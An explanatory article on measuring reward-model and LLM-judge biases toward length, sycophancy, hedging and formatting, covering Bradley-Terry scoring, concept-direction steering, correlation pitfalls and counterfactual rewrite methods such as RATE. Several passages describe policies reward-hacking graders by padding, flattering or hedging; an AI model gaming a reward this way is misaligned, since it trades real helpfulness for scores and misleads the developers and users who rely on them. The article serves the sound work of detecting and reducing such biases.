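# Measuring how reward models respond to steered concepts such as length, sycophancy and hedging

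## Graders, concept directions and spurious preferences

In language model training, a grader is a model that scores another model's answers so that developers can keep the best ones or train the other model to produce similar ones. The two main kinds are reward models, which are language models adapted to output a single number for an answer, and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to write out a score or preference. The use of graders grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score stands in for human raters' opinions.

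Such a score is only a proxy for quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how a model trained too hard on it gives verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Graders often score an answer higher because it is long, agrees with the user, sounds confident or has headings and bullet points. Researchers can measure how strongly these features affect the score by looking for correlations in ordinary answers, by rewriting answers and scoring both versions, or by changing the grader's internal state. One way to change the internal state is steering, in which researchers add varying amounts of a concept to the grader's activations and record how the score changes. In practice, researchers need to know which measurement best forecasts how a model will behave after training on the score.

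### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A human annotator or a prompted language model labels which answer is preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that these labels are judgements, not ground truth, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and an annotator may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. The data can therefore be biased before training begins.

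The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score $r$ and makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. A gap of 3 would raise the chance to 95% and cut the loss to 0.05. If the scores were equal, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.693. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the zero of the scale is arbitrary, because only the gap enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score, for example, would leave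 the probabilities and losses unchanged.

Reward models also score on different scales. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured the typical gap between preferred and rejected answers in two open reward models and found 4 to 10 units for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A raw change in score therefore means little without comparison to the ordinary spread of that model's scores.

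Using the formula in reverse, to calculate score differences from preference rates, shows how a reward model acquires a bias. Suppose annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their labels perfectly will score the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher, because it has learned the annotators' preference for length.

The number itself comes from the reward head. A language model reads the prompt and the answer as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token, its hidden state. To build a reward model, developers take off the part that predicts the next token and put a single linear layer in its place. This layer multiplies each entry of the last hidden state, $h$, by a learned weight and adds up the results:

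$$r = w^\top h + b$$

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe uses only the output at the final token and discards the rest. The final token's output can be used to score the whole answer because its hidden state draws on everything before it. A large example is the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which puts a linear predictor on top of the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and trains it on human preference pairs. Some designs differ, such as ArmoRM, which has a head with 19 separate objectives and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so no single set of weights $w$ describes it exactly.

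An LLM judge, which has no reward head, reads instructions, the user's prompt and one or more answers, then writes a verdict. Lambert reprints an influential judging prompt from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, in which the judge must give a short explanation followed by a letter for the winner. The judge must also ignore the length of the answers, an instruction which suggests that the prompt's designers expected length to bias verdicts. A judge's verdict can also be graded. *GRAM* (2025) trains a language model to predict the letter A or B and uses the probability of the letter as the strength of the preference.

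Judges can also supply rewards for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge marks an answer true or false on each item of a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of items it meets. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first two items earns 5/6. A feature such as confident tone can therefore move this reward only by changing the judge's verdict on an item, whereas it can shift a reward model's score by any small amount.

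According to research reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), both kinds of grader give higher scores to longer answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) argues that such biases are most worrying when the judge supplies the training reward, because a model can then learn to exploit them instead of improving its answers.

### Activations and concept directions

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input, whereas its weights stay the same across inputs. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, keeps a vector of activations for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.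 In the Skywork model, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token and runs through 32 layers. After the last layer, it is rescaled and passed to the reward head.

A concept direction is a vector in this space that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, build a direction for hedging from pairs that share a question and an answer. One version reads "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and then gives the answer; the other begins "The answer is". They run each version through the reward model, save the final-layer hidden state at the last token, average the hedged states and the plain states separately, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length one:

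$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}} \rVert}$$

Suppose each average had two numbers instead of 4,096, with the hedged average at (4, 1) and the plain average at (1, −3). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Nadaf subtracts within each pair and then averages, which gives the same result when every example has a partner.

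Averaging over the pairs cancels whatever is specific to one question, since it appears on both sides, and keeps what the hedged versions have in common. The hedged template is seven words longer than the plain one, so a direction from these pairs probably captures a little length as well as hedging. The method also assumes that the model represents a concept as a direction. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, may hold for some concepts and fail for others.

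### Four biases and the test of spuriousness

A preference is spurious when a feature changes the score but should not if quality is held fixed. An experiment can show that the feature changes the score, but deciding whether it should requires a judgement about what the answer is for. Each of the four biases below requires a different judgement.

Length bias is a grader's tendency to score an answer higher or lower because of its length. A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it covers a case that the short one skips. Lambert notes that average users often like longer, complete answers, but that someone rating quickly may mistake length for thoroughness. Fein and colleagues separate bias from deserved credit using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, where a solution can get longer without becoming more correct. For each problem, they gathered a concise correct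 solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased grader should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded. Their test requires only that length not affect the reward when correctness stays the same. It is much harder to apply to an essay or a piece of advice, because no final number shows whether quality has stayed the same.

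A test for sycophancy has to account for the user's stance as well as the answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming what a user says or implies even when the facts or good judgement point the other way. Its formal measure scores how strongly an answer endorses the user's stance, but counts only prompts where that stance is false, since agreeing with a user who is right is correct. Fein and colleagues make the same distinction using two terms from earlier work: progressive sycophancy is agreement with a correct suggestion, and regressive sycophancy is agreement with an incorrect one. They keep only the questions that the reward model gets right when the user offers no opinion. On these questions, it should always agree with a correct user and never with a mistaken one. The filter keeps the test fair, since a reward model that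 can't identify the right answer on its own might reasonably rely on the user's suggestion.

Hedging bias is a change in score because an answer expresses uncertainty. It is usually a penalty. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which LLM judges marked down expressions of uncertainty but humans did not. Hedging should still affect the score, because it makes a correct answer less useful and an incorrect one less harmful. Fein and colleagues propose that a grader competent at the task should score the plain correct answer highest, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged incorrect answer and the plain incorrect answer.

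A reward model can therefore legitimately score a correct answer a little lower when it is hedged. But suppose it gives 4 to the plain correct answer, 1 to the hedged correct one, 2 to the plain incorrect one and 0 to the hedged incorrect one. These scores break the order twice, because the plain incorrect answer scores higher than both hedged answers. The opposite fault, favouring hedging too much, also occurs. Lambert lists uninformative hedging among the signs of over-optimisation in early chat models.

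Formatting bias is a change in score caused by formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. Nadaf tests for it by comparing the scores of plain prose and the same content with markdown headers and bullets. Of the four, this is perhaps the hardest to classify as legitimate or spurious. Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information it presents. Numbered steps, for example, make a recipe easier to follow. By the definition above, a preference for formatting is legitimate when the layout helps the reader or the user asked for it, and spurious when the formatting adds nothing, as with bullets on two sentences that read well without them.

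### How a score shapes a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that produces the answers, and the base policy is that model before developers apply the reward to it. They apply the reward in two main ways.

Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's weights. The base policy draws N answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the grader's preferences affect the final answer more. In an extreme case, the base policy flatters the user in 20% of its answers and the grader scores every flattering answer above every non-flattering one. A flattering answer then wins 59% of the time with N = 4 ($1 - 0.8^4$) and 97% of the time with N = 16.

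Reward training changes the weights, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left unchecked, it can end in repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If the new policy produces some answer ten times as often as the base policy did, that answer contributes log 10, about 2.3, to the estimate. At λ = 0.1 this costs 0.23 units of reward, and the bonus of 0.41 for length in the earlier example would more than cover it. Most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. Shapira and colleagues write its weight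 as 1/β, so a larger β in their results means a weaker penalty and more pressure from the reward.

Researchers can measure a suspected hedging bias in a grader in four ways. The first is to correlate score with hedging across ordinary answers. The second is a text edit, which rewrites an answer so that only the hedging changes and compares the two scores. The third is steering, which leaves the text unchanged and adds the hedging direction, multiplied by a chosen dose, to the grader's activations. The fourth is removal, which deletes the part of the activations along that direction and checks which scores change.

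The outcome to forecast is policy drift, the change in how often a policy shows an attribute after selection or training on the reward. In the flattery example with N = 4, the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 59%. Drift depends on the base policy as well as the grader, because a policy that almost never flatters produces almost no flattering answers for the grader to select.

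## Correlations between reward and surface features in ordinary answers

The simplest way to look for a bias is to study ordinary answers without changing them or the reward model. Researchers score the answers, measure a surface feature such as length, and calculate how closely the score and the feature vary together. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the score rises in a straight line with length, −1 when it falls in a straight line, and 0 when there is no linear trend. The Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of the raw values.

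### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical StackExchange posts. RLCD is synthetic. A language model writes both answers, with a hint in the prompt that makes one of them worse.

The labels favoured length only slightly, with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models' scores followed length much more closely. The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated score with length among those eight. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a linear fit on length would therefore account for about half of the variation in score among answers to one prompt (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

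A slight preference for longer answers in the labels can produce a strong correlation between length and reward, because correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, not how much it rises. If a reward model has learned little else, even a small bonus for length will account for most of the differences between its scores. This probably happened on WebGPT, where the reward model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual comparisons during training and found that most score gaps stayed near zero. The large gaps mostly favoured the longer answer, even where annotators had preferred the shorter one.

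They also tried balancing the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but accuracy on WebGPT also fell, to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62, so an imbalance in the labels can't fully explain it.

A reward model that the same researchers trained to recognise harmless answers had a negative correlation with length, about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is often the harmless choice. Newer general-purpose reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues measured overall Spearman correlations with length of 0.27 for a Skywork model and 0.37 for one from Allen AI, before any attempt to remove the correlation.

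### Agreement with the user

Length is easy to count, but agreement needs a reader. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 read 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. For each of 23 features, GPT-4 recorded which answer had more of it. The features included truthfulness, politeness, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

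$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount. The regression estimates the weight $\alpha_i$. Because it includes all the features at once, each weight describes pairs that differ in one feature and match on the others.

The regression predicted 71.3% of human choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the chance of preference by more than about 6 percentage points. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of only 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also raised the chance of preference. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone ranked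 above agreement, which is the closest this study comes to measuring a penalty for hedging.

Sharma and colleagues checked the result by refitting the regression on six subsets of the data. They also left out features one at a time, to simulate a cause that nobody had labelled. Individual weights changed, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The features included conciseness and informativeness but not length.

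Their agreement feature also did not distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that distinction in three sets of human comparisons, including HH-RLHF. An LLM judge assessed whether each user claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

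| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and the most common result in all three datasets was a tie. Much of the preference comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers and strongly favoured those that validated invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when agreement is preferred because a dataset is full of valid claims, a model trained on it can learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

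### Formatting and completeness

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold type. These counts are hard to interpret on their own, because a longer answer has room for more of all three.

In mathematical reasoning, some formatting also shows whether the model finished its work. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features in a language model's activations that mark good reasoning, using 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning runs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A selected subset of these features separated the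 two groups of answers cleanly.

The groups differed in much simpler ways, though. The median high-reward answer had 1,211 words and the median low-reward answer had 453. Among high-reward answers, 99% put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of low-reward ones. All high-reward answers closed their reasoning block, compared with 83% of low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, the box and the closed block separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but that estimate is rough, with a reported spread of ±0.20. Length alone reached 0.60, and a classifier that read the words of the answers but not the activations reached 0.75 on held-out data.

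Nagilla and colleagues conclude that most of the separation reflects whether the solution is complete. A concept direction for "good reasoning" built from these two groups would probably also represent completeness to a considerable degree.

### Confounding

Completeness is an example of a confounder, a third factor related to both the surface feature and the score. Unfinished solutions are usually shorter and get lower scores, so length and score rise together even if length itself has no effect on the score.

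Correctness can have the same effect. Suppose a grader gives 2 points to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one, whatever its length, and that it scores these 200 invented answers:

| Answers | Correct (2 points) | Incorrect (0 points) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Short | 40 | 60 | 0.8 |

Long answers score 0.8 higher on average than short ones. This difference is the reward gap for length, and the correlation between being long and scoring well is about 0.41. However, padding a short answer would not raise its score. Comparing only correct answers shows this, since long and short ones both score 2.

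A grader can also add points for length and still show no correlation between length and reward, if longer answers are wrong often enough to cancel the bonus.

Researchers can match answers on correctness in the table because they know which answers are correct. For advice or an essay, they must choose which features to hold fixed, and they can miss one or hold fixed too many. If an answer is more informative because it is longer, for example, a regression that holds informativeness fixed also excludes the reward that length deserves for adding information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, a 2025 paper on removing length bias, acknowledges that a correlation of exactly zero between length and reward may not be the right target, since users sometimes ask for longer answers.

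Asking a model for longer answers does not isolate length either. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Rubric scores rose by 0.058 per additional 1,000 characters. The detailed answers also had more chances to meet the criteria, and the paper attributes the slope to length and content together.

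A correlation therefore cannot show that a feature causes a higher score. But it shows which features occur together in real answers, which matters when a grader selects among them. Suppose a base policy produces answers in the proportions of the table, and the grader picks the better of two, with ties broken at random. The share of long answers rises from 50% to 60% because correct answers are more often long, even though length does not affect the grader's scores. A test that changed only length would find no effect and would miss this drift.

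The correlation between reward and a surface feature depends on the answers being scored as well as on the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the weights of the best linear fit to its scores. They stress that the same reward model can have different weights on a different set of answers. A correlation used to predict a policy's behaviour should therefore be measured on that policy's own answers. Even then, it may stop holding once training has changed those answers.

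### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

The prompt itself can be a confounder. *ERR+* (2026), which proposes a reward for more efficient reasoning, notes that harder prompts draw longer answers. It therefore measures each answer's length against the average for other answers to the same prompt. A correlation pooled over prompts mixes that kind of comparison with differences between one prompt and another, and the two can point in opposite directions, as in this invented case:

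| Prompt | Answer lengths (words) | Scores | Scores after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 100, 150 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 350, 400, 450 | 7, 6, 5 | 3, 2, 1 |

Across all six answers, the correlation between length and the original scores is 0.79, but within each prompt it is −1. Best-of-N sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would select the shortest answer for both prompts. Someone relying on the pooled correlation would wrongly expect it to select longer answers.

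The last column subtracts 4 from every score for prompt B. The pooled correlation drops to −0.26, but the choices stay the same. Scores from real reward models can shift in the same way, because Bradley-Terry training leaves any constant shared by all of a prompt's answers undetermined, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise*. Lamparth and colleagues add that such a constant does not change the optimum of reward training with a KL penalty either. Researchers therefore need the within-prompt correlation, the kind Singhal and colleagues reported, to forecast the effect of selection or training.

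*PIKA* (2025) compared length with reward for 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The pooled correlation was 0.31, and the longest answer had the highest reward on 30.8% of prompts. The paper takes this as a sign that length is not the dominant factor. But random choice would pick the longest answer only 20% of the time, so length did help predict the winner within a prompt.

The same distinction complicates a test by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They sorted solutions to mathematics problems into bins by length, averaged the normalised reward in each bin, and took the standard deviation of those averages. A reward model with the same average in every bin would score zero. Their own model, which tries to separate features that should affect the reward from those that should not, scored 0.03. Two methods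 designed to remove length bias scored 0.09 and 0.12, and a version of their model without the separation scored 0.14. The standard deviation doesn't show the direction of the trend, but their plots show that the standard reward model and the other baselines gave lower rewards to longer solutions, the opposite of the usual bias.

Yang and colleagues used only the preferred solutions, which in this dataset are the correct ones, so differences in correctness cannot explain the trend. But each bin pools solutions to different problems. If harder problems need longer solutions and also receive lower scores, the average score will fall with length even if the reward model scores short and long solutions to the same problem equally. The flatter curve could mean that the new model depends less on length, or that its scores vary less from problem to problem. Repeating the test within each problem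 would help distinguish these explanations.

Pooled scores matter when developers filter a training set by keeping the highest-scoring answers across many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on human-rated answers by subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but for six reward models, the average helpfulness of the top-scoring 30% of answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The score differences between prompts had carried information about quality, which best-of-N sampling never uses.

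## How counterfactual text edits estimate the effect of an attribute

In the invented example of 200 answers, long answers scored higher only because more of them were correct. Editing the text of an answer to change only its length would show this, because the score would stay the same, but it is hard to change length without changing anything else.

### The missing answer

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute much as a medical trial defines the effect of a drug. Let $W$ be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it. Each prompt $X$ has two possible answers, $Y(1)$ with the attribute and $Y(0)$ without it, which match in every other respect. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference between their scores:

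$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

If a policy hedged, no dataset contains a version of that answer with the same content, tone and layout but no hedge. The reward gap compares different answers, whereas a counterfactual edit is an attempt to write the missing version.

The result also depends on which answers the researcher edits. The effect on the treated (ATT) averages only over answers that already have the attribute, so for flattery it measures how much the scores of flattering answers would fall if the flattery were removed. The effect on the untreated (ATU) measures how much the scores of the other answers would rise if flattery were added. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group. Reber and colleagues warn that the ATT and ATU can differ substantially. If a base policy rarely flatters, the ATU is probably the better guide to training,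 because training could add flattery to most of the policy's answers but remove it from only a few.

### Rewriting twice

A language model can produce the missing answer by rewriting the existing one. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter, for example, but to "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o also corrected spelling, removed stray HTML tags, tidied the formatting and made the tone slightly more formal. If the grader responds to any of these changes, the difference in score between the original and the rewrite includes their effect as well as the effect of the attribute.

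RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, corrects for this with a second rewrite. The rewriter takes its own output and restores the attribute, and the researcher compares the two rewritten versions with each other. Suppose a reward model scores a hedged answer as follows:

| Version | Hedged | Last written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Policy | 2.0 |
| Rewrite | No | Rewriter | 1.4 |
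| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | Rewriter | 1.7 |

With a single rewrite, hedging appears to add 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 to the reward. With two rewrites, it adds 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3. RATE attributes the remaining 0.3, which is the difference between the two hedged versions, to the rewriter's style, which this reward model scores lower than the policy's.

Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of answer $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. For an answer that has the attribute, the double-rewrite estimate is

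$$R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

and for an answer that lacks it, the estimate is

$$R(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$$

Averaging the first expression over its group gives the ATT, and averaging the second gives the ATU. If an LLM judge compares answers in pairs, the researcher gives it the two rewritten versions and averages its preferences.

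The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum of two parts:

$$R = R_{W,Z}(X, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(X, \xi)$$

$Z$ stands for features that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for features that it may change, such as punctuation. The other assumption is that every rewrite draws $\xi$ from the same distribution, regardless of the original text and of whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute. Both rewritten versions then have the same expected value of $R_\xi$, so subtracting their expected scores leaves only the effect of $W$. The original's $\xi$ came from the policy, so it does not cancel when the original is compared with a rewrite. Under these assumptions, and with bounded scores, Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased and that their error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For any single answer, the two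 draws of $\xi$ still differ by chance, so the 0.3 in the example means little until it is averaged with many others.

The second assumption fails if the rewriter's side effects depend on the direction of the edit. If the rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, RATE's estimate of the effect of length will include the effect of bullet points.

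A second rewrite can't restore content that the first one removed. In one printed example, the rewriter had to make a summary of treatments for anxiety less helpful and produced "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that helpful again, it requested more details from the user. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.117, and the double-rewrite estimate is slightly negative. In this case, the single-rewrite estimate is closer to the truth. The rewriter also never saw the user's prompt, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem for attributes like helpfulness.

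### How well RATE performed

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a case where they could assume the right answer. They used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and film reviews as the answers. An accurate classifier should not rate a review as more positive because it is longer, so the effect of length should be close to zero. They built 11 samples of about 9,150 reviews each, and the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100% across the samples. The reward gap between long and short reviews grew as the correlation between length and positivity strengthened, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

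They ran a similar test with the reward model ArmoRM on 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, making helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex as well. The true effect of helpfulness is unknown, but it should not change with the sample. The reward gap between helpful and unhelpful answers rose, while the single-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant and the double-rewrite estimate changed even less. These tests are good evidence that editing estimates an attribute's effect better than correlation does, but weaker evidence that the second rewrite is needed.

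Better evidence for the second rewrite comes from testing whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. One review began with "Imagine" and was full of typing errors. The rewriter changed the opening to "Picture" and corrected the errors, and the score rose from 0.064 to 0.096. The second rewrite restored "Imagine" but not the errors, and the review scored 0.095. Starting with a vowel therefore appears to lower the score by 0.032 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but by only 0.001 when the two rewrites are compared.

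The correction can be as large as the effect. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen length edits to answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations, with ArmoRM's scores for all three versions of each answer. They do not report averages for these examples, but they can be calculated from the scores. The single-rewrite effect of being longer is positive in all eight and averages 0.019, while the double-rewrite effect is positive in five and averages 0.002. Compared with the typical gap of 0.02 to 0.10 that Nadaf measured for ArmoRM, 0.019 would be a noticeable length bias and 0.002 almost none. Eight examples are far too few to determine the size of the bias, but the two methods also gave very different estimates in the full sample.

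The second rewrite is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Templates, model rewrites and evidence-guided edits

A fixed template can produce counterfactual pairs without a rewriter. The hedging pairs of Fein and colleagues make the same change every time, so no other edits vary from one pair to the next. But the result applies only to the template's wording. A reward model might penalise "I'm not entirely sure" but accept "the evidence is mixed".

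Using a model to rewrite answers produces more varied text and works for attributes that no fixed phrase can add. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses RATE's double rewrite to make answers longer, more structured, more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer. It reports skew, which is how often the reward model prefers the edited version. Skew is easy to compare across reward models with different scales, but it counts a reward gain of 0.01 the same as a gain of 5.

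He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, make smaller edits and do not choose the attributes in advance. They train a language model to propose why a reward model scored one of two answers higher, for example because it "directly answers the question before providing additional context". Another model then checks that the higher-scoring answer clearly shows this behaviour and the other shows little or none of it, and copies out the relevant phrases as evidence. The method drops proposals that fail this check. For the rest, a rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, using the phrases as a guide to where to edit. The reward model then scores both edited answers.

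To test these edits, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers and had two LLM judges rate each rewrite from 1 (failed or heavily altered) to 10 (a minimal edit that changes only the target). They compared their method with a direct request to add or remove the behaviour and with random changes.

| Method | Adding (GPT-5-mini) | Removing (GPT-5-mini) | Adding (GPT-4.1-mini) | Removing (GPT-4.1-mini) |
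|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-guided | 9.60 | 9.32 | 9.49 | 9.19 |
| Direct request | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Random change | 3.17 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 4.21 |

The evidence helps mainly with removing an attribute, perhaps because it identifies the words to take out. Some of the advantage may come from the initial check, which discards ambiguous cases. GPT-5-mini also both wrote and judged the edits.

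Even with scores above 9, edits can change more than the target. In an example from He and colleagues, the target behaviour is asking the user which kind of wave they mean. The weaker answer ended with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The edit replaced this with the clarifying question, and the score rose by 2.47. Removing the clarifying question from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.31. Part of the larger change probably came from deleting the irrelevant question.

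He and colleagues count a proposal as fully successful only if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. They do not rewrite twice, but this test gives some protection against the effect of the rewriter's style. If the reward model favoured that style, a behaviour with no effect would appear to raise the score both when added and when removed, and so would fail the test. For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of proposals from one trained explainer passed, compared with 36% from GPT-4o and 21% from a method that uses a fixed list of attributes.

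A proposal can also pass the test because an answer's very low score was partly due to an accident of wording that almost any rewrite could remove. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when LLM reviewers scored rewritten scientific papers, low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall. RewardExplainer always adds the attribute to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, so the same tendency would help its proposals pass. Applying the test to random edits of the same pairs would show how much it helps.

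### Separating the attribute from the act of rewriting

Every edit changes the wording as well as the attribute. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call this a compound treatment and show that it can be misleading. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model's answer changed 14.9% of the time. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

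Their remedy is a control edit. They measure what fraction of the tokens the target edit changes, then have a model paraphrase the same text while changing a similar fraction. They count an effect as sensitivity to the attribute only if it is larger than the paraphrase's effect. When they applied this control to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method still detected a small gender bias in a separate test on occupations, so it does not erase every effect.

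These experiments used language models answering questions, but the control would work equally well for a grader. It matters most for measures that ignore direction, such as how often a verdict changes, because random sensitivity to wording inflates them no matter how many answers are tested. In a mean change in score, random changes cancel out over many answers, but a consistent preference for the rewriter's style remains, and RATE's second rewrite is meant to remove its effect.

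Another control is to edit the same original in opposite directions. Li and colleagues had two models rewrite 120 conference submissions so that, for example, the paper's contributions were more prominent in one version and less prominent in the other. Across five LLM reviewers, the first version scored 0.192 higher than the original on average, but the second also scored 0.049 higher. If the two edits are equally strong, the effect of prominence is half the difference between these figures, about 0.07, and the effect of rewriting itself is their average, about 0.12. Testing only the first version would then have overstated the effect of prominence almost threefold.

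The measured effect also depended on which model did the rewriting. When the instruction was to put more emphasis on the reported evidence, the mean gain under the standard review prompt was 0.081 with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter and 0.320 with Opus 4.8. A second rewrite by the same model cannot correct for this, because the two models may interpret the instruction differently and so change the attribute by different amounts. Researchers should therefore repeat the measurement with at least one other rewriter before treating an edit effect as a property of the grader.

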